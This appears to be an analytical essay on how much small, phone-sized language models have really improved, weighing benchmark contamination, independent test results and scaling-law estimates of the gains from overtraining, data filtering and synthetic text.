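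### Evidence on newer small models

No one seems to have published a repeat of GSM1k on the small models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is about Qwen's models, which set many of the recent records.

Reinforcement learning greatly raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, even with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Such rewards shouldn't teach a model any mathematics, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the jump mainly to contamination. On newly generated calculation problems, the same model improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed with inverted ones, so it could learn to solve unfamiliar problems, but only from accurate feedback.

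*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model, but not in Llama or OLMo models. This is a good reason to discount Qwen's scores on older math tests. It is weaker evidence of contamination on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro, or in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models.

Even after exact copies of test questions are filtered out, training data can still contain semantic duplicates, which ask the same thing in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many in the training data of OLMo 3, despite the developers' strong efforts to remove duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control test stayed flat. Training on duplicates of one programming test, MBPP, also raised scores on another,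 HumanEval, so a gain on both isn't strong evidence of general improvement. Both are among the five tests used to derive the Densing Law.

### Private and public tests

Developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, so a model tuned to public tests should do relatively worse on private ones. A 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 tests found this pattern. It measured the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model doing so. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

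The comparison covers open models of all sizes, not small models specifically. Contamination is also only one possible explanation, because the private tests cover different skills, some are only partly private, and the companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly. Epoch's estimate that models on a gaming card lag by 6 to 12 months rests largely on public tests. If small models also fall about four months further behind on private tests, that lag would become 10 to 16 months, though this is only a rough guess.

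### Independent tests of phone-sized models

Developers usually report their own scores, often for full-precision models that wouldn't fit on a phone. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, in the compressed version a phone would load. Its August 2026 results, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, vary widely by test.

| Test | What it measures | A leading score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition math | 96% | Nanbeige4.2-3B |
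| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 79% | Qwen3.5 9B (non-reasoning) |
| BFCL | Choosing and using software tools | 77% | Qwen3.5 9B (non-reasoning) |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 59% | LFM2.5-2.6B |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts | 15% | Ornith-1.0-9B |

Qwen reports a GPQA score of 81.7 for Qwen3.5-9B, and an outside tester came within three points of that using a version compressed to 4 bits. The two tests may have used different settings, but the result is reassuring because it shows no sign of a 10-point exaggeration, which would have put the model's progress in doubt.

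The MATH-500 result is much less informative. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 96% and came third, so there's little room left to measure improvement, and some Qwen models seem to have memorized the questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions private, which makes contamination less likely, but the low scores there probably have more to do with how few obscure facts a small model knows.

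The results also depend on how long a user will wait. On an iPhone 17 Pro, Nanbeige4.2-3B produces about 14 tokens per second, or 850 in a minute. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in a minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B's average score fell from 63 to 18, and Qwen3.5 9B's (with reasoning) from 61 to 14. LFM2.5-8B-A1B had the highest score under this limit, at 47. Much of the recent progress is therefore available only to people who can wait several minutes for an answer.

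Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, ran the speed tests that determine the one-minute ranking. Artificial Analysis says it validated Liquid AI's method and ran the intelligence tests itself. It left out long, multi-step agent tasks because small models score near zero on them.

### Gains on newer tests

Much of the improvement remains on tests published after the models were trained, which suggests that contamination doesn't explain most of it. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test assembled from statements of knowledge and published in December 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 23.6. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version of the same size released in August 2025, scored 33.5, close to the 37.3 of Qwen3-32B, a model eight times as large. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 20.1, but that result is harder to interpret because even a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.0.

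Microsoft's Phi models, which did badly on GSM1k, also improved on newer material. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) tests models on questions built from research papers. On the computer science questions, Phi-3 mini scored 21.9 and its same-sized successor, Phi-3.5 mini, scored 27.6. These scores may be unreliable, though. On the same questions, Qwen3-14B scored 4.3 and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 24.0, which looks more like a problem with the test setup than a difference in ability.

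On the problems in *BeyondBench* (2025), which are designed to resist contamination, Qwen3 4B scored 58.6 and Google's Gemma 27B scored 58.1. The Qwen model needs less memory, but it generated about eight times as many tokens per problem, so the two models used roughly the same compute for each answer.

For frontier models, the evidence from new tests is stronger. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, which adds recent competitions and research problems as old ones become too easy. The best average score across its tests rose from 45% to 84% in a year. That doesn't show that small models improved as much. A similar record for small models over several years would be very useful.

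Known kinds of inflation can't fully explain the gains at a fixed size. Llama 3 8B scored 30.0 on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, barely better than guessing, while the compressed Qwen3.5 9B scored 79 in independent testing. If contamination added 22 points to the newer score, as much as the largest effect in the MuSR experiments, the model would still score 57 without them. That is about the same as Phi-4, which has about 1.5 times as many parameters and was among the best models of its size in late 2024.

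The pace of improvement is less certain. Measured on the broader exams, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every five to seven months. This estimate avoids the problem with effective size, but it is still vulnerable to contamination. If newer models were trained on more copies of old test questions than earlier models were, the true halving time is longer.

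## What did earlier changes in training practice do for small models?

Four changes in how developers train models account for much of the progress of small ones. The first corrected a mistake, so its gain can't be repeated. The other three still produce gains, but each has limits. Even so, models with about 30 billion parameters have improved at a nearly constant pace since early 2023, because new sources of gains have so far appeared as old ones weakened.

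### From larger models to more text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where N is parameters, D is tokens and C is training compute. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, which would mean roughly 3.2 times as much of each for the same increase in compute.

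These rules differ greatly for large models. For Chinchilla's training budget, the older rule calls for about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat the much larger Gopher. Later researchers traced the older rule's error to Kaplan and colleagues' use of small models, their omission of embedding parameters and a flaw in how they started their training runs.

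Gundlach and colleagues assume that the newer rule is right and estimate how much compute the correction saves. By their formula, it saves almost none at 10¹⁹ operations. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical training run in 2023, and by a factor of about 14 at Chinchilla's budget. The real savings were probably smaller, because developers didn't follow the old rule exactly. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters rather than the 800 billion the old rule called for.

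Once developers divide their compute well, they can't gain more by correcting how they divide it. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calls this shift "a one-time effect".

Counting this correction as steady progress exaggerates how quickly the model size needed for a given score has fallen. Scientific American reports that the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction, or a halving every three to four months. But Chinchilla had already scored 67.5% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, or a halving about every six months, which is close to the pace on MMLU since 2023.

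### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of running a model after training, as Meta's researchers pointed out when they released LLaMA in February 2023. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion tokens, or 77 per parameter, and reported that it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests.

Much of this gain was the Chinchilla correction again, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than 2 per parameter. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how far that held GPT-3 back. With their fitted constants, the irreducible loss, the penalty for finite size and the penalty for finite text add up as follows:

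GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

LLaMA-13B: 1.69 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 2.02

The formula predicts that the two models are about equally good, even though LLaMA-13B used only a quarter as much training compute. If Meta had stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss would have been 2.10. The comparison is rough because the two companies trained on different text, and Meta's may well have been cleaner.

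Meta then went much further, training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion version. Llama 2 7B scores 98 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, and Llama 3 8B, released nine months later, scores 116. The 70-billion versions rose from 114 to 123, so the small model gained twice as many points. These scores are uncertain by several points, and Meta improved the quality of its training text as well as increasing the amount.

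Larger models got much less text for their size. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 96 tokens per parameter for Qwen2-72B and 26 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, both from June 2024.

Unlike the Chinchilla correction, overtraining can be repeated, but with diminishing returns. By the same formula, training on ten times as much text cuts the data penalty by only about half.

### Why frontier models shrank

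Until 2023, people expected the best models to keep getting larger. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. If the trend had continued, the best models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil instead estimates about 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The companies didn't publish these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. He then used a model of serving costs to estimate GPT-4o's size. He says the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the figure for Claude is closer to a guess.

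Erdil attributes the reversal largely to demand. As more people used AI products, running the models became a large part of developers' costs, which gave them good reason to train smaller models on more text. He also cites the Chinchilla correction, distillation from larger models, synthetic training text and long reasoning, which makes fast generation more valuable. Most of these methods also help models that run on a phone, so small models probably benefited from large companies' work to cut their own costs.

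He didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That forecast may not have held for OpenAI. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, OpenAI's flagship stayed at around a ninth of GPT-4's size until at least August 2025.

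No one outside the companies knows how large closed models are in 2026. Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, based on how many obscure facts it could recall. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that removing faulty questions and changing the scoring lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but it cautions against trusting that figure too. Li then got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion using other settings, and conceded that the method can't yet size closed models reliably. All these figures are far above Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, so frontier models may have grown again, but the evidence is weak.

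Open models have grown. In December 2024, the best ones were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that the largest open model released by Chinese developers in each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. But total parameter counts exaggerate the change. Inkling, the large model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses fewer parameters per token than Llama 3.3.

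### Reasoning models and the faster frontier

Before September 2024, developers mostly tried to improve models through more pretraining. OpenAI then released o1-mini and o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. On that index, o1-mini scored 136.6, almost 7 points above the best model of June 2024.

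Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference between those two rates. The best score without reasoning hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Over the next 12 months it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. So progress had picked up before o1 appeared, and continued in models without reasoning.

The same data show no acceleration for models of around 30 billion parameters. The table compares some of these models with the best model of any size at the time.

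| Model | Released | Index score | Best model at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 106.9 | GPT-4 (three weeks later): 126.2 | 19.3 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | GPT-4: 126.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1: 142.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158.6 | 16.2 |

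The score rose by 11.6 points a year from LLaMA-33B to Gemma 2 27B, and by 11.3 points a year from Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 4 31B. The later rate is 12.5 if the endpoint is instead Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 145.0 in April 2026. The earlier rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 8 to 18 points a year, given Epoch's interval for LLaMA-33B. But these numbers show no clear jump that matches the arrival of reasoning models.

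The gap in points between small models and the frontier more than halved by mid-2024, while frontier models were improving slowly and getting smaller. The gap has since doubled, but the lag in months has not, because the frontier now gains more points per month.

### What the gains consist of

Researchers who try to explain this progress usually measure compute efficiency, which is how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older one.

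In the first of two sets of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues varied individual features of a small transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Most features reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

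They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grow with compute. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

where a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute increases. They found α = 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. A transformer without four improvements made since 2017 had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version.

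These curves imply a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs when extended to the compute of a typical 2023 model. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms have improved much more slowly at small scales than people had assumed. They measure scale by training compute, not parameters, and a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, some 55 times their figure for a typical 2023 model. A phone-sized model can therefore get the larger gains found at high compute if its developer has a large budget. The experiments can't show how much a heavily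 overtrained model benefits, because the fitted curves describe models whose size is well balanced with the amount of training text.

Researchers introduced transformers in 2017 and the Chinchilla rule in 2022, both before LLaMA, so neither can explain much of the improvement in small models since then. Most of that improvement must come from things that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better data and new kinds of post-training.

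The size of their estimate is also fragile. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. Varying the difference between the two values of α by 25% gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another version of the check gives an even wider range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, objects to extending the curves so far beyond the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, which seems overconfident.

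Patel and Han (2026) ran the best direct test of data's contribution in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ training operations, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

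Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold gain, so here too the improvements seem to overlap. At this rate, the compute needed to reach a given score halves only every 18 months.

The researchers suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. But they trained their models with about 1/70,000 of the compute used for Llama 3 8B, and heavy overtraining needs far more text than strict filters leave. They also didn't test synthetic text or post-training.

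### Much faster estimates

Other estimates are far higher. Ho lists one from 2025 by Aaron Scher, who measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. For each level of Artificial Analysis's index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold when he weighted the levels by how much he trusted them.

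Scher is very cautious about these numbers. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a single model with a wrong compute estimate can distort a trend line. His compute figures mostly leave out post-training and don't include the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer. He also accepts that newer models may be better tuned to the tests. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. Ho's guess is 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

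Patel and Han's rate and Scher's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Patel and Han measure how much public recipes and text have improved without using a stronger model's output. A developer who is catching up can use that output and also add reasoning training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and math tests as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of capability.

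The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability can also fall faster than model size. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model that outscored it seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model took less compute to train because only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active, but the memory needed fell by a factor of only 2.4. It was also more expensive to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

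### Are the gains running out?

A pessimist could say that small models have benefited from a series of one-off corrections to mistakes, such as training on too little text and letting models answer without reasoning first. On this view, progress will slow when no such mistakes are left.

The record so far fits better with a succession of new sources of improvement than with a few corrections that were running out. If the gains had come from those few corrections, they should have slowed for models of about 30 billion parameters at some point after 2023, when the Chinchilla correction was already standard practice. These models kept gaining 11 or 12 points a year, first with overtraining and better text, and later with reasoning as well.

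This pattern held for three years, but that is no reason to expect it to hold for a fourth. A new source of gains may not appear in time, and Qwen's MMLU-Pro scores show slower progress when the models have to answer without reasoning.

The newer gains also require more compute. The Chinchilla correction gave developers a better model for the same training compute, and the model was smaller, so it took less compute to run. Overtraining adds compute once, during training, while reasoning adds it to every answer.

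## How much further can more and better training data go?

A phone-sized model that has already trained on tens of trillions of tokens can gain little from more text alone, because its small size now limits it far more than any lack of text. Better text can probably help more, but it is hard to say how much more, since most experiments on text quality use far less training than a 2026 phone model gets.

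### The ceiling on more text

An estimate of the ceiling needs good constants for the loss formula, and the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues published have a known fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot, and fitted the formula again. Their constants match the runs better. The original researchers confirmed the reason, which was that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The new fit is

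L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the penalty for finite size (the middle term) is 0.221. The table shows how the penalty for finite text (the last term) shrinks as the developer adds tokens.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Data penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 20 | 0.214 | 2.252 |
| 1 trillion | 250 | 0.085 | 2.123 |
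| 36 trillion | 9,000 | 0.023 | 2.061 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 2.038 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the loss penalties for limited model size and limited data are about equal. At 36 trillion tokens, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3, the size penalty is almost ten times the data penalty. Training on 36 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion takes 36 times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.062. Unlimited text beyond that would lower it by only another 0.023.

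Doubling the model's size can achieve the same gain with much less training compute, if the device has room for the larger model. By the same formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to match the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion, using less than a tenth of the training compute. After about 5 trillion tokens, it would match a 4-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text.

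These losses can also be converted into capability density, which Xiao and colleagues measure against a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. If the fit above describes the reference model, its data penalty is 0.085. To match the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the reference model would need a size penalty of 0.158, which means about 10 billion parameters. The smaller model would then have a density of about 2.6. With unlimited text, its density would be about 4.

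On broad exams, the model size needed for a given score has halved every five to seven months. At that pace, a density of 2.6 equals only seven to ten months of progress, so more text can explain only a small part of the progress since early 2023, when Meta trained its smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens.

These figures are calculated from a fitted formula, not measured. The original runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so even 1 trillion is outside their range, and the fit describes one mix of text. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested much higher ratios, training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found that fits based only on ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ones. The next table repeats the calculation with the constants they fitted to all their runs and with the original constants of Hoffmann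 and colleagues.

| Source of the constants | Density of a 4-billion model at 36 trillion tokens | Density with unlimited text | Tokens an 8-billion model needs to match a 4-billion one with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.6 | 4 | 5 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues | 2.8 | 7 | 44 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5.7 | 34 | 68 trillion |

The first two fits nearly agree at 36 trillion tokens but disagree beyond that. The third predicts much larger gains from extra text, but it is the one with the known fault. Such fits can also be very unstable. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that the constant A for models trained on Wikipedia was either 239 or 4.3 million, depending on which ratios of tokens to parameters the training runs covered. A density of roughly 3 at 36 trillion tokens seems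 a reasonable guess, but the ceiling of 4 could easily be too low.

### Why developers overtrain anyway

If doubling the model is so much cheaper, it may seem odd that developers train small models for so long. The reason is the cost of running the model afterwards, which Sardana and colleagues add to the cost of training:

total compute = 6ND + 2NU

U is the total number of tokens the model will process in use. A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, which raises the first term, but it needs less compute for each token it processes in use.

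The best choice therefore depends on how much the model will be used. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained in the Chinchilla way, and who expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it, can save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. The adjustment is much smaller with light use. If a developer wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects only 100 billion tokens of use, the best size is 6 billion parameters.

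These savings are useful but not enormous, and the calculation leaves out memory, which matters most on phones. A 13-billion-parameter model that is cheaper overall is no help if it doesn't fit. Computation on the phone also drains the user's battery and makes the user wait, but adds nothing to the developer's bill. Once the device determines the model's size, training on more text is one of the few ways left to lower the loss.

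Training on more text also keeps improving small models. The smallest model that Sardana and colleagues trained, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios their budget allowed, at most 1,000. This is consistent with the ceiling, because loss never stops falling in the formula either, but each further drop needs far more text than the one before.

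### Does overtraining make models fragile?

Before release, developers fine-tune a base model (train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers), and they also quantize it if it will run on a phone. In two papers, overlapping groups of researchers warned that long pretraining makes both steps more damaging to the model.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion one on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on standard exams. It performed about as well as the version from 1.5 trillion tokens. Adding the same amount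 of random noise to a model's parameters also hurt it more the longer it had trained.

No such reversal appeared in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so a 7-billion-parameter model might still show the reversal with more training.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar problem with quantization. After 465 pretraining runs, they described the extra loss from rounding the parameters as

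δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

where P is the number of bits per parameter and C, a, b and g are fitted constants. Since a and b are nearly equal, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Past a certain point, more text would make the quantized model worse. This would be a serious problem for phone-sized models, which train on thousands of tokens per parameter and usually run at about 4 bits. But Kumar and colleagues checked their formula only up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens.

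Later work suggests that much of the damage comes from the learning rate, a setting developers can change that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from quantization stayed fairly steady for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate. The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the error was about the same regardless of the number of tokens. When they repeated the analysis of Kumar and colleagues with a different learning-rate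 schedule, the damage grew more slowly with extra text in one model and barely grew in another.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. SmolLM3 began to forget much more of its general ability at exactly the point where its pretraining learning rate fell. They concede that part of their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues had tried to rule out the learning rate as the explanation by lowering it to zero for every model, in tests on models with up to 90 million parameters. Longer training still made the models more fragile. So the amount of text probably matters, but less than the first results implied.

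Fine-tuning and quantization probably do more harm late in training because the model settles in a place where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. If something shifts the parameters by a small amount Δ, the loss rises by roughly

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the shift and κ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. It makes little difference whether the shift comes from new training examples or from rounding.

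Developers can therefore train for flatness. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with a method that nudges the parameters in the direction that raises the loss most, then calculates the next training step from there. This roughly doubles the computation in each step, so they used it only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion. Compared with ordinary training, the model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on math and lost 40% less when quantized to 4 bits. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for the simpler fix of not lowering the learning rate at all. None of these remedies has a published test on a phone model trained on tens of trillions of tokens, but the side effects of overtraining look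 manageable and give developers no strong reason to stop.

### What better text can change

A developer can also improve the text instead of adding more of it. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds quality to the loss formula in a simple way:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q is 1 for the cleanest text and lower for worse text, and γ is a fitted constant. In this formula, cleaner text has the same effect as more text, so its benefit has the same limit. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, text worth ten times as much per token would double the density of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, but would raise it only from 2.6 to 3.3 if the model were trained on 36 trillion.

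That may be too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that data quality has no effect on the size penalty. If cleaner text frees parameters that a small model would otherwise use on spam and broken web pages, the size penalty should also fall, leaving more room for improvement.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, made many people take this idea seriously. It describes phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing code, trained on only 7 billion tokens of text. About 6 billion came from the web, filtered for "textbook quality", and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as textbooks and exercises. Training took four days on eight graphics cards, and phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval. A version with 350 million parameters solved 45%.

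phi-1 covered a single narrow skill, though, and its last stage of training used short coding exercises, which is also what HumanEval consists of. Since training on near-copies of one programming test can raise scores on another, some of the gain may have come from practicing the right kind of question. The result also can't separate the effect of clean text from the effect of learning from a much larger model.

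#### Filtering

Results from controlled studies are more mixed. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept about 2%. The researchers trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any filtered version. Larger models even learned something from documents whose words they had shuffled.

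The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, however, still did worse after about 150 passes through the unfiltered sample than when trained on data from four of the five filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

In text per parameter, a phone model is much closer to the smallest model. The 15-million-parameter model had about 45 tokens of raw text per parameter, while the 330-million one had about 2. A 4-billion-parameter model with access to the whole 240-trillion-token archive would have 60,000. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full archive may beat a filtered version at around 10³⁰ training operations. To use that much compute, a 4-billion-parameter model would have to train on the archive about 170,000 times. Their advice to drop filters may suit future frontier models, but developers of small models should keep filtering.

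It is less clear how strictly to filter training data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that a tiny set of excellent documents makes poor training material because it lacks variety. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, found that training several times on a smaller, cleaner collection worked well. After instruction tuning, a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of it beat a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly selected text, while using about 30% less training compute. These findings are compatible if the best approach is to filter fairly strictly but stop before the text becomes too uniform.

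#### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages or write new documents to use as training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when this works. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and to write textbooks from scratch.

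At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to generate the training text didn't necessarily improve it, so a developer doesn't need a frontier model to do this.

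Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. A rewriting model fixes or drops much of what a good filter would have removed, so developers who already filter their data should expect a smaller gain. *BeyondWeb* (2025) uses a stricter baseline and compares its synthetic collection with another strong one. Its collection raised average scores by 3.1 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, 2.0 for a 3-billion one and 2.6 for an 8-billion one. The researchers work for a data-curation company, which has an interest in the result.

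Synthetic text may suit small models better than large ones. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the advantage of mixing in synthetic textbooks shrank as models grew. Microsoft's Phi researchers, who have used synthetic text more than most, say it especially helps reasoning but can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge.

### How much text is left

The web holds far more text than developers want to use. Mohri and colleagues sampled from a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens from before 2023, which a popular strict filter cuts to about 3.8 trillion. They cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text. Four passes through the strictly filtered text come to about 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. A developer who wants 36 trillion tokens has to filter less strictly, repeat more, find other sources or make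 synthetic text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a public collection, are text that models rewrote. That share, 30%, is close to the one that worked best for Kang and colleagues.

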